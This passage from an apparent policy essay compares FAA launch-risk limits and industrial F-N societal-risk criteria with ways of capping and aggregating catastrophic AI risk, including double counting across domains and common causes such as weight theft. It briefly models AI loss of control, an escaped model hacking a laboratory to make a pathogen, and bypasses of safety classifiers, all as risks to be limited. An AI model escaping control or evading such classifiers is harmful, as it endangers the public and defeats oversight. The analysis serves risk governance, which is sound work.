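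### Combining the limits and raising them

The FAA combined the limits and raised the total at the same time. It also decided to round estimates to one significant figure, so a total of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes, while 151 rounds up to 2 in 10,000 and fails. To separate the effects of combining the limits and raising the total, the table includes a rule the FAA did not adopt, a combined limit of exactly 90. All risks are in expected casualties per million launches.

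| Debris | Toxic release | Blast | Total | Three limits of 30 | One limit of 90 | Rule adopted in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 149 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 92 | 9 | 50 | 151 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The launch with a risk of 80 from debris alone is less dangerous in total than the first launch, but it failed under the old rule. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) describes a very similar real launch in December 2015, when SpaceX planned to fly the first stage of a Falcon 9 back to Cape Canaveral. The Air Force estimated a risk of 118 in a million, or 86 if the base evacuated visitors, press and non-essential staff. Almost all of the 86 came from debris, so SpaceX needed a waiver. A combined limit of 90 would have allowed the launch without one.

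The launch at 149 passes only because the FAA also raised the limit and rounded. ACTA objected that rounding let commercial launches carry about 50% more risk than Air Force and NASA practice allowed, and that the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant". The FAA answered that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell the two apart. The Delta II rocket had failed in 9 of 227 launches, yet valid methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failure on one mission. For a new rocket that has succeeded twice, one of the FAA's methods gives a 28% chance of failure, with about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

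This uncertainty justifies reporting fewer digits, but not a more lenient limit. An estimate of 149 in a million could mean a true risk of 75 or 300 in a million. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which with rounding would in effect be 95 in a million. The FAA said this would imply too much precision, although its own rule allows an estimate of 149 in a million and prohibits one of 151.

Any launch that met the three old limits would also meet the new one, because the old limits added up to only 90. So the FAA's experience doesn't show how companies would respond to a total limit that forced them to reduce risks the old limits allowed.

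### Separate budgets for launch and re-entry

The FAA kept some limits separate and split one combined limit. The old rule set a limit of 30 in a million for debris from launch and re-entry together. Since 2016, launch and re-entry have each had their own limit of 100 in a million, which covers all the hazards of that phase.

The main reason for separate launch and re-entry limits is that someone decides after launch whether to go ahead with re-entry. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Mission Risk Restriction for Reentry and a Reentry Vehicle* (2010) concerns SpaceX's first Dragon capsule, whose mission had a total risk of 47 in a million but less than 30 in a million in each phase. SpaceX would check the capsule in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down. The two phases can also involve different companies, and they generally endanger different people. Under a single limit, a launch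 that reached the limit would rule out any re-entry, however safe.

Suborbital flights kept a single risk limit for the whole flight. Sierra Nevada, a space company, wanted two limits. Its competitor XCOR pointed out that these vehicles must come down, typically within about four minutes, and that nothing happens between going up and coming down that could change this. The FAA agreed with XCOR.

ACTA found a gap between the two budgets for orbital missions. If the check in orbit fails and the operator can't repair the vehicle, its orbit decays until it comes down out of control. The launch budget ends when the vehicle reaches orbit, and the re-entry budget starts with the final check before a planned descent, so neither includes this risk. The FAA acknowledged the gap but said the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries.

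A later waiver suggests how large the risk left out of both budgets can be. In 2024 SpaceX asked for two risk budgets for Starship test flights that would almost reach orbit. Starship would fall back without anyone deciding to bring it down, so the usual reason for a second budget didn't apply. The FAA still allowed 100 in a million for each phase and 200 in total, according to the Federal Register (2024). It reasoned that the planned path would almost certainly drop any dangerous debris in the Indian Ocean. If Starship instead reached orbit and came down at random, the risk would be 40 to 50 times the 100-in-a-million limit. The FAA counted avoiding this risk in SpaceX's favour, even though ordinary orbital missions don't have to include it in either budget.

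### Limits for individuals and other groups

In 2016 the FAA left the limits on individual risk unchanged because it had never waived them and companies can almost always reduce the risk to one person by reasonable means. For single-use rockets, no member of the public could face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty from any one hazard.

That changed with Part 450, which the FAA issued as *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020). It merged four sets of rules, and the FAA (2026) announced in March that all licensing now takes place under it. The current text, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limits individual risk to 1 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast combined. The maximum risk a single-use rocket may pose to any one person has therefore fallen from 3 in a million to 1 in a million. Unlike the 2016 merger of the collective limits, which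 loosened them, this merger made the limits stricter because the FAA kept the number the same.

Part 450 still has separate limits, but they mostly depend on who or what is at risk. Workers at neighbouring launch sites have a collective limit of 200 in a million and an individual limit of 10 in a million. The FAA (2019) justified these higher limits by saying that the workers must stay for security or to avoid disrupting other launches. Aircraft and critical assets, such as important satellites, have their own limits.

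People on ships now count towards the main collective limit, which previously excluded them. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), a group of industry and government representatives advising the FAA, complained that the agency had added this risk without raising the limit, so some missions it used to approve might no longer qualify. A fixed total is supposed to have that effect, but the committee also made the stronger objection that the FAA never explained why the same number was still right.

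The FAA also asked the committee to consider a yearly risk budget for the whole industry, with limits for each mission based on the rocket's capabilities, such as how much it can carry to orbit. Such a budget would cap the total risk each year, whereas a limit per launch, like a limit per AI model, lets the total rise with the number of launches. The committee did not reach unanimous agreement.

### Applying the example to AI

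The FAA's case against separate limits for each hazard is the same as the earlier argument for one limit on the total risk from AI. But the FAA could act on it because debris, gas and blast all cause serious injuries, so their risks can be compared. AI developers also have to consider financial damage and loss of control.

A launch is also a single event, with a planned path and a population that analysts can map, whereas people may use an AI model for months in ways its developer didn't foresee. The FAA's estimates draw on hundreds of commercial launches and thousands of government ones, yet the agency trusts only their first digit. Assessors don't yet know even the first digit of the probability of loss of control, for which the range given earlier was 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

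An AI regulator could still borrow the idea of separate limits before and after a decision. A developer often uses a model internally before deciding whether to release it, so one limit could cover internal use and another could cover release. The regulator would then have to look for a gap like the one ACTA found. If a developer decides a model is too dangerous to release but keeps the weights, and someone steals them a year later, the harm might fall under neither limit.

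## Individual and societal risk criteria from hazardous industries

The FAA's main launch limit is on expected casualties, so one accident with 100 casualties counts the same as 100 accidents with one casualty each. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear power and dangerous transport often treat the large accident as worse. They typically limit both individual risk (the yearly chance that a given person is killed) and societal risk (the yearly frequency of accidents that kill many people).

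### Why regulators limit both

Individual risk is the product of two probabilities, as TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, explains:

IR = P(accident) × P(death if the accident happens)

*Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* recounts a 1972 Dutch calculation that used this formula to find a negligible level of risk. The Dutch parliament had accepted that the sea might flood coastal areas once in 10,000 years. A flood would kill about 1 in 1,000 residents, so each resident's yearly risk of dying in a flood was 1 in 10 million.

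Individual risk doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. Suppose two chemical plants each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills everyone nearby. If 10 people live near the first and 10,000 near the second, individual risk is the same at both, but only the second could cause a national disaster. A limit on large accidents would restrict the second plant, but it wouldn't protect a family living alone beside a very dangerous one.

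The Dutch government's 1989 policy said that hazardous activities should expose nobody to more than a 1 in a million chance of death per year. This limit stops society from shifting risks onto particular groups, such as people who live near chemical plants or airports, according to *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* (2003), a report from the Dutch public health institute RIVM. The government also wanted accidents that could kill many people at once to be proportionally less likely.

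The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reasons in much the same way. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* derives a limit on individual risk from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. But a risk that is low for each person can add up to a total that society won't accept, as the reaction to a railway disaster can show. UK policy therefore requires regulators to consider both the risk to each person and the total risk, according to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*.

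### How to build an F-N curve

Regulators often show societal risk on a graph called an F-N curve. N is a number of deaths, and F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2 | 100 |
| Explosion | 20 | 10 |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 |

F(N) is the sum of the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least N people. All three accidents kill at least 2, so F(2) is 111 per million years. Only the explosion and the toxic cloud kill at least 20, so F(20) is 11. F(200) is 1, and the curve drops to zero above 200 deaths.

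You can also get the plant's expected deaths from the curve by adding up F(1), F(2) and so on to F(200). The sum is 600 deaths per million years, the same as multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results. But two plants with the same expected deaths can have very different curves.

A regulator can then draw a limit that the curve must stay below:

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. If both axes are logarithmic, the limit is a straight line with slope −a.

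With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A plant whose curve follows this line has the same expected deaths from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people as from those that kill 100 to 1,000. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer, and expected deaths fall tenfold from each range to the next. A regulator who sets the steeper line is therefore showing extra aversion to large accidents, by tolerating fewer expected deaths when many people die together.

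European practice has converged on roughly the steeper line, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009). The limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents with up to one death, and it drops by a factor of 100 for each tenfold rise in deaths. HSE gives only one point, regarding the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The table compares the example plant with the European line and with a line of slope −1 drawn here through HSE's point, in accidents per million years.

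| Deaths, N or more | Example plant | European line | HSE's point, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 11 | 2.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.025 | 50 |

The plant is well within the extended HSE limit. It also meets the European line for small accidents, but its risk of a toxic cloud is 40 times what that line allows. The two limits differ partly because they have different purposes. HSE's point marks where risk becomes intolerable, and companies below it must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

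### Where the numbers come from

HSE divides individual risk into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is generally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, well below the limit for workers.

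HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It usually advises against significant developments where the risk to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million a year, partly because refusing permission costs much less than making existing sites safer. So even one regulator can have several limits for the same kind of death.

The societal figure comes from industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that criteria based on this case may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

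The origin of the 1 in a million figure is less clear. Some writers think the number is largely symbolic. Others trace it to the belief that industry should not expose people to more risk than natural hazards such as floods and lightning do.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for individual risk applies to people within 1 mile of a power plant, and its goal for societal risk applies to the population within 50 miles. The commission compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, when it considered how much risk society accepts. It uses the goals to decide whether nuclear plants need new general safety requirements. An AI regulator could similarly use a risk threshold to set capability thresholds.

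Regulators agree much more about individual risk than about large accidents. Many use 1 in a million a year for individuals, but Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. UK criteria for transporting dangerous substances are the least strict, with 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels are the strictest, with 1 in a billion unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion acceptable. A risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under the UK criteria but 100 times the level that is unacceptable under the Swiss ones. The criteria cover different activities, so this doesn't prove that the Swiss care more about large accidents. But an AI regulator that wanted to copy an established figure could justify almost any choice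 within a range that spans a factor of 100,000.

### A Dutch limit for each source and for all sources

Dutch radiation policy once combined a limit for each source with a higher limit for all sources together. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) gives the figures. The government assumed that each sievert of radiation adds 2.5% to a person's chance of dying from cancer. It limited each source to 0.04 millisieverts a year, which works out at a 1 in a million risk:

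0.00004 sievert × 2.5% per sievert = 1 in 1,000,000

The government expected this limit to keep the total from all sources below 0.4 millisieverts, or 1 in 100,000. The total should stay within that level as long as nobody receives the full dose from more than ten sources. In 1994, parts of the policy were not yet formally in force.

RIVM (1990) estimated that a phosphorus plant, the phosphate fertiliser industry and gas mantles for lighting each exposed some people to a risk above 1 in a million, the limit for a single source. The highest total risk for people with unusual exposure was 5 to 6 in a million, or 8 in a million for someone who both lived in a high-exposure area and had habits that raised their exposure, such as a particular diet. These sources therefore needed action under the single-source limit, although nobody's estimated total exceeded the limit for all sources combined.

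The government found it harder to apply its limits to other hazards. By 2003 at least 37,000 Dutch residents had an individual risk above 1 in a million from hazardous substances and air traffic, including 14,000 near stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and 19,000 near airports. The government planned to reduce the risk around LPG stations by 2010, but a new aviation law allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 around airports. RIVM saw this as a conflict between protecting everyone equally and spending money where it does the most good.

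The Health Council of the Netherlands was also dissatisfied with how Dutch policy handled risks that accumulate. Its report *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) pointed out that an assessment could cover one LPG station or every LPG station in the country. If 1,000 stations each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed ten or more people, each would be exactly at the European line, but together they would cause about one such accident every century.

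An AI regulator could copy the Dutch pair of limits by capping individual risk at 1 in a million a year from each developer and 1 in 100,000 a year from all developers together. If the thirteen developers with published frameworks were all at their limits and their risks were separate, the total would be 13 in a million, which is above the combined limit of 10 in a million. With ten developers or fewer, meeting the limit for each developer would be enough to meet the combined limit.

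### What the same numbers would permit for AI

A chemical plant endangers the people around it, but an AI model could endanger nearly everyone. If a regulator limited individual risk from AI to 1 in a million a year, a world of about 8 billion people could still expect 8,000 deaths a year:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

Those deaths could come from 8,000 separate accidents every year, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people, or a 1 in a million yearly chance that everyone dies. The average person's yearly risk is 1 in a million in each case, so an individual limit doesn't distinguish between them.

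HSE's upper limit on individual risk to the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Applied to everyone in the world, that limit would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year, or about a 1% chance per century that everyone dies. HSE didn't write the limit for such cases, and it would normally also apply its separate test for large accidents. But a developer that quoted only the individual limit could describe an enormous risk to humanity as one that regulators already consider tolerable.

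If each of the four AI domains had an individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year, expected deaths could reach 32,000 a year. An individual risk limit is meant to protect a person whatever the cause of death, so it fits best with one limit on total risk.

State laws on frontier AI count an incident with more than 50 deaths as a catastrophe but don't limit its probability. HSE's societal criterion would fill that gap, since it sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If a regulator applied this limit to each of thirteen developers, and their risks were independent, the yearly chance of such an accident could reach 0.26%, or about 2.6% over a decade. If it applied the limit to the whole industry, each developer's share would average about 1 in 65,000 a year. Neither version would cover the laws' other two kinds of harm, serious injury and financial damage.

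Koessler and colleagues describe both kinds of criterion and include an F-N diagram in their paper on AI thresholds, but they propose no numerical limits for AI. They think AI's benefits may be too different from those of other industries for regulators to copy existing limits, so a systematic comparison of costs and benefits may be necessary. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the aviation and nuclear limits with AI companies' capability thresholds, but they don't propose an equivalent for AI either.

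Two of the AI documents described earlier contain probabilities, but only as examples. METR's template uses a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure, which is 500 times HSE's frequency for 50 deaths, although such damage may kill nobody. The template and the memo on risk tiers don't give numbers of deaths for their percentages, so these can't be plotted on an F-N curve.

### Four domains under one line

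Suppose an AI regulator adopts a line with a slope of −1 that permits a disaster with at least 100 deaths once in 1,000 years. The table shows invented frequencies for four domains, in disasters per 10 million years.

| Deaths, N or more | Cyber | Biological | Chemical | Loss of control | Sum | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 150 | 100 |
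| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each domain is below the line at every size shown, but the summed curve is above it at 10,000 deaths. A regulator would miss this if it checked only the individual domains, or if it checked the total only at 100 deaths.

The regulator could prevent the problem by allowing each domain a quarter of the line. But it would then have to reject the biological risk at a million deaths, which is 0.6 when only 0.25 is permitted, even though the total risk at a million deaths is within the limit.

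Adding the four curves can also understate the danger. Suppose a cyberattack that kills 60 people and a chemical release that kills 60 each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Neither counts toward F(100). But if the theft of one model's weights leads to both at once, the combined disaster kills 120 people and should count toward F(100). Analysts therefore have to look for such common causes before adding the curves.

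Hazardous industries generally add up the risks from all the accidents that could happen at a site. In a quantitative risk analysis, assessors combine all the accident scenarios to calculate individual and societal risk. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* criticises an earlier Danish method because it set criteria for each accident scenario without saying how to combine the scenarios. AI developers that judge each hazard domain separately also don't say how to combine the risks across domains.

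An F-N line also fixes a weakness of a simple limit on the total. In an earlier example, a developer could replace a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a small cyber disaster with the same risk of a biological disaster that kills a million people, and still meet such a limit. The line in the table permits a disaster with a million deaths only once in 10 million years, so the new biological risk would be 1,000 times too high. The regulator doesn't need a biological cap to prevent this, because the line sets separate limits for disasters of different sizes.

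The way regulators treat whole industries still gives some support for separate limits. HSE found that other major UK industries were increasingly adopting the approach it had developed for nuclear power, but not always with the same limits, because people accept some risks more readily than others. An AI regulator could likewise argue that people fear an engineered pandemic more than a cyberattack with the same death toll, which would justify a stricter limit on biological risk in addition to the limit on total risk.

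### Sites, attackers and consent

HSE applies its 50-death criterion to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical storage and manufacturing that one company controls within a site boundary. AI has no such boundary. Companies sell access to their models worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues think a limit may have to cover harm anywhere. Other companies adapt the models and build them into their own products. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list these dependencies or to determine who is responsible where one system connects to another.

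HSE also counts a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, as one activity, even though neither is confined to a single site. An AI regulator could similarly count everything that one developer controls, including all its models, as one activity, and assign the systems that other companies build to those companies. It would need a further rule for models with published weights, which the developer no longer controls.

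A site also helps regulators identify who is most at risk. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (HSE), assessors consider hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people outside the site. For a chemical plant, these are usually the nearest neighbours. HSE already allows a hypothetical person to have an assumed way of life as well as a fixed location. For AI, assessors could define these people by their circumstances, such as a patient on life support in a hospital with poor cybersecurity. Doing so would reveal an unfair concentration of risk that an average over 8 billion people would hide.

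Deliberate harm is harder to fit into these criteria because attackers, unlike failing pipes, can respond to safeguards. Suppose a developer blocks most help with cyberattacks, and the cyber risk falls from 6 to 2 in 100,000. Some of the attackers switch to chemical weapons, and the chemical risk rises from 1 to 4 in 100,000. With a cap of 5 on each domain, the developer has gone from failing to passing, even though the total risk has fallen only from 7 to 6. A limit on the total would judge the developer by that smaller reduction.

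Attackers can also choose the target. An accident may release toxic gas on an empty road, while a terrorist would wait for a crowd. An F-N curve based on accidents would therefore underestimate the frequency of large attacks. This is a reason to estimate the curve differently for attacks, and perhaps to trust it less, but a regulator may still want to limit how often attacks kill thousands of people.

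People usually accept more risk from activities they choose. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. At a Dutch safety congress in 1975, one speaker called for limits on involuntary risks to be 1,000 times stricter than the 1 in a million he thought people accepted for voluntary ones. An AI-enabled pandemic could kill mostly people who had never used the model that contributed to it. The speaker's limit of 1 in a billion would mean 8 expected deaths a year worldwide, compared with 8,000 at 1 in a million.

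A lack of consent is a reason for a stricter limit, but it doesn't determine how to divide the limit between domains. Someone who uses a chatbot hasn't agreed to the risk of either a biological attack or a loss of control. Consent might matter more for companies that give an AI system access to their own computers, since they accept some of the risk to themselves.

### When the largest accident could kill everyone

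The accidents HSE had in mind can kill only about as many people as live near an industrial site. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so the choice of slope matters a great deal. If a regulator extended HSE's point with a slope of −1, it would permit an event that kills all 8 billion people to occur about once in 800 billion years. The European line would permit the same event at a frequency of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, and an individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year would permit it once in a million years.

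Nobody could show that a model meets either of the first two figures. Even for ordinary chemical plants, research teams have calculated risks that differ by orders of magnitude. A developer that had to prove its model met the European line up to 8 billion deaths could never release anything, whatever its safeguards.

The lower end of the scale has a different problem. Extending HSE's point down to a single death would permit only one fatal event per century. That may be reasonable for one chemical site, but hundreds of millions of people can use the same AI model, so isolated deaths unrelated to catastrophe might already put the model over the limit. A regulator could start the line at 50 deaths and deal with smaller harms under other rules.

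It could also stop the line at, say, a million deaths and set one fixed limit for anything larger. Assessors would then have a frequency they could at least discuss, but the limit would treat a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone as equally bad.

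## Counting harms that belong to more than one domain

Most of the sums so far assume that each possible harm belongs to one domain, but some harms belong to several. If attackers use a model to break into a laboratory and then use the stolen data in a biological attack, a developer's cyber team and its biological team may both include the attack in their estimates. Adding the two estimates would then count it twice. The attack could also be left out of both estimates, because each team leaves it to the other or doesn't think of it.

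Separate catastrophes can share a cause. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, the theft could lead to a cyberattack and a separate biological attack. Both should count, but they are more likely to happen together than two unrelated catastrophes.

### One scenario in two domains

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 3 in 100,000 from scenarios that involve only cyber, 4 in 100,000 from scenarios that involve only biology, and 2 in 100,000 from cyber intrusions that help a biological attack. The cyber team reports 5 and the biological team reports 6, because both count the shared scenarios. Their figures add up to 11, but the true total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. If the limit on the total is 10, the developer appears to have exceeded it but is actually within it.

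The inclusion-exclusion formula corrects the error by subtracting the overlap:

P(cyber or biological) = P(cyber) + P(biological) − P(both)

5 + 6 − 2 = 9

This ignores the tiny chance that two unrelated catastrophes happen in the same year. An assessor who knows only the two domain totals can't use the formula, because the true total could be from 6 (if every cyber scenario is also a biological one) to 11 (if none is).

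The formula gets longer with more domains. If an escaped model hacks into a laboratory and uses what it finds to make a pathogen, the harm belongs to three domains: cyber, biology and loss of control. Adding the three domain totals counts this harm three times. Subtracting the overlap between each pair of domains then removes it completely, so the assessor has to add it back once. With four domains there are eleven overlaps: six between pairs, four between groups of three, and one between all four.

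Such overlaps are common in lists of AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats CBRN attacks and a sudden loss of control as separate risks, but its example of a loss of control is a superintelligent AI that creates biological weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, warns that not every catastrophic scenario fits its categories neatly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) lets its categories overlap so that assessors cover more hazards and notice how they interact. This makes sense for finding hazards, but assessors should not then simply add up the categories.

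### Ways to avoid double counting

The simplest solution is to assign each scenario to one domain. The table shows the risks in the example under each rule, per 100,000 a year.

| Where the shared scenarios count | Cyber | Biological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both domains and twice in the total | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| In the domain where the pathway starts | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| In the domain of the final harm | 3 | 6 | 9 |
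| In both domains but once in the total | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The last three rules all give the right total, but they can lead to different decisions if each domain also has its own cap. With a cap of 5 per domain, the developer complies if each scenario is counted in the domain where it starts, but breaks the biological cap under the other rules. A developer that chooses its own rule can therefore pick one under which it complies.

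A regulator could instead assign scenarios according to who carries out the attack. In Chin's descriptions, humans carry out CBRN attacks and an AI causes a sudden loss of control, so a biological attack by an escaped model would count as loss of control. But Chin lists the attacker in cyber offence as "variable", because AI agents could in theory carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. The regulator would need a further rule for those attacks.

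Classifying by final harm works well for a biological attack that begins with a cyber intrusion, but badly for loss of control. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), some researchers consider loss of control a harm in itself, but it is more commonly seen as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. On the second view, every death that an escaped model causes belongs to another domain, such as biology or cyber, and the risk from loss of control is zero by definition. The total would still be right, but the team that keeps models under control would appear to be preventing no harm.

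Assessors can avoid these choices by modelling the pathways together. Anterola and colleagues currently add up the harm from different cyber pathways as if they were separate, but acknowledge that they aren't. For example, criminals can use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks. Suppose stolen passwords cause $20 million of damage a year, $8 million of it through ransomware, and ransomware causes $30 million in all. The sum is $50 million, but the true damage is $42 million. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a more mature model use an attack tree, a diagram that branches wherever an attack could develop in different ways. Expected harm is then

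E[H] = P₁H₁ + P₂H₂ + … + PₙHₙ

where each P is the probability of one end point of the tree and each H is the harm there. An attack reaches only one end point, so its harm counts once, however many domains it passed through.

A full attack tree for every domain would take a lot of work, but a regulator can get much of the benefit from a shared list of scenarios. Each scenario would have one probability and as many domain labels as apply. The biological cap would cover every scenario with a biological label, including those that start with a cyber intrusion, since the biological team may be able to stop them too. The total would count each scenario once. This is the last rule in the table. It resembles what Wisakanto and colleagues call "focused aggregation", in which assessors link each scenario to broader risk categories and can group the same scenarios differently for different audiences.

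The list also makes it harder to exaggerate the overlap. A developer with domain totals of 5 and 6 could claim an overlap of 4 and report a total of 7. With a shared list, it would have to identify the scenarios that make up that overlap.

If nobody has made such a list, the regulator can use the plain sum as a cautious upper estimate. With two domains, double counting can at most double the total. This error matters when the total is close to the limit, but it is small compared with the thousandfold range in the earlier estimate for loss of control.

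### How nuclear engineers treat common causes

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with common causes because reactors depend on backup equipment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of power, and works forward through what each safety system might do.

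Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. A flood or a maintenance mistake could disable both. Analysts can add such a cause to the fault tree as an event of its own. If they can't list every shared cause, they can use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

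Here q is the chance that one pump fails. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 in 10,000. That is about eleven times the chance for independent pumps (1 in 10,000), even though nine out of ten failures of each pump are independent of the other pump. A third pump of the same kind would barely help, because the shared causes would probably disable it too. A pump with a different design and power supply would help more.

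The same model can describe a safeguard bypass. Suppose a developer has one classifier to block dangerous biology requests and another to block dangerous cyber requests, and for each classifier there is a 10% chance per year that someone finds a reliable way around it. If the bypasses are independent, the chance that both classifiers fail in the same year is 1%. If half of the bypasses that work on one also work on the other, the chance is about 5%. Two classifiers built on the same underlying model might well share weaknesses.

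### Weight theft as a common cause

An event tree is a good way to represent weight theft. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone steals a model's weights. After a theft, there is a 4% chance of a cyber catastrophe and a 2% chance of a biological one, and the two are independent. The risk of theft then adds 4 in 100,000 to the yearly cyber risk and 2 in 100,000 to the biological risk.

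The table compares these risks with two risks of the same size that have no common cause. All figures are yearly probabilities.

| | Common cause | No common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber catastrophe | 4 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Biological catastrophe | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| At least one | 5.92 in 100,000 | 6.00 in 100,000 |
| Both | 8 in 10 million | 8 in 10 billion |

As in the earlier example of four catastrophes with one cause, expected harm is the same in both columns if each catastrophe does the same damage whether or not the other happens. The common cause makes it a thousand times more likely that both happen, but only a limit on very large disasters, such as an F-N line, would reflect this.

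Theft of a model's weights can also cause very large harm in a single year, even if it adds little to expected harm. By Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates, a developer of one of the most advanced models would have to cut its exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to bring the extra cyber harm down to $1 billion a year. Suppose a developer does this by restricting access but still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of weight theft each year, and stolen weights cause twice as much harm as public access would. The possibility of theft adds only about $130 million a year to expected harm. But in the year after a theft, the cyber harm would be about $130 billion, and the biological risk would rise too.

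Assessors also need to use the same probability for the common cause in every domain. If the cyber team puts the chance of theft at 1 in 1,000 and the biological team puts it at 1 in 10,000, at least one estimate is wrong, and so is the total. If both teams leave theft out because the company has a separate security team, the total is 6 in 100,000 too low. The security team could estimate the chance of theft, and each domain team could estimate what would follow.

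### Combinations that no single assessment covers

Two catastrophes can do more damage together than they would separately. If a cyberattack shuts down hospital computers during a pandemic, more patients die of the disease, and hospitals take longer to restore their computers because staff are ill. A common cause makes the two more likely to coincide, which raises the expected harm. The cyber and biological teams would both miss these extra deaths if each studied its own catastrophe in an otherwise normal year.

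Combinations of abilities can also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose one group a year attempts a biological attack and needs data that a laboratory keeps secret. The biological team estimates a 1% chance that the group gets the data and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it succeeds with the data, for a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The cyber team finds that the model would give the group a 20% chance of breaking into the laboratory, but records only the cost of repairing the computers. If the group can use the model to break in and get the data, the risk of a successful attack rises to 20 in 100,000 a year. Each assessment could be correct within its own domain, but adding them would still miss most of the danger.

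Wisakanto and colleagues propose looking for these cases by taking the features of an AI system in pairs, such as a capability and an area of knowledge, and asking whether the two together create a new pathway to harm, strengthen an existing one or change its nature. Some dangers appear only when three features combine. They give the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to other systems, which might plan sophisticated attacks that it couldn't plan without all three. There are too many such combinations to check one by one, so they recommend drawing on a catalogue of threats that people have already observed or imagined. Their workbook includes this analysis only in its more demanding versions, so a quick assessment would leave it out.

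Wisakanto and colleagues also list "propagation operators", which are ways a risk can spread or grow between the steps of a pathway. In one example, careless developers use AI-written code, automated scripts exploit its flaws, and the same weakness appears across critical infrastructure, which eventually makes coordinated attacks possible. Assessors can sometimes estimate these steps with economic or network models, but for steps that take place in society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect them to rely mostly on structured expert judgement.

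Chin analyses six risks separately, but acknowledges that real risks are more connected. For example, a race to develop AI could end with an authoritarian government using AI to carry out a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that looks for accidents caused by interactions between components that each work as intended. The method suits this problem, but they have so far applied it only to a simple control system, not to groups of AI agents or systems that improve themselves.

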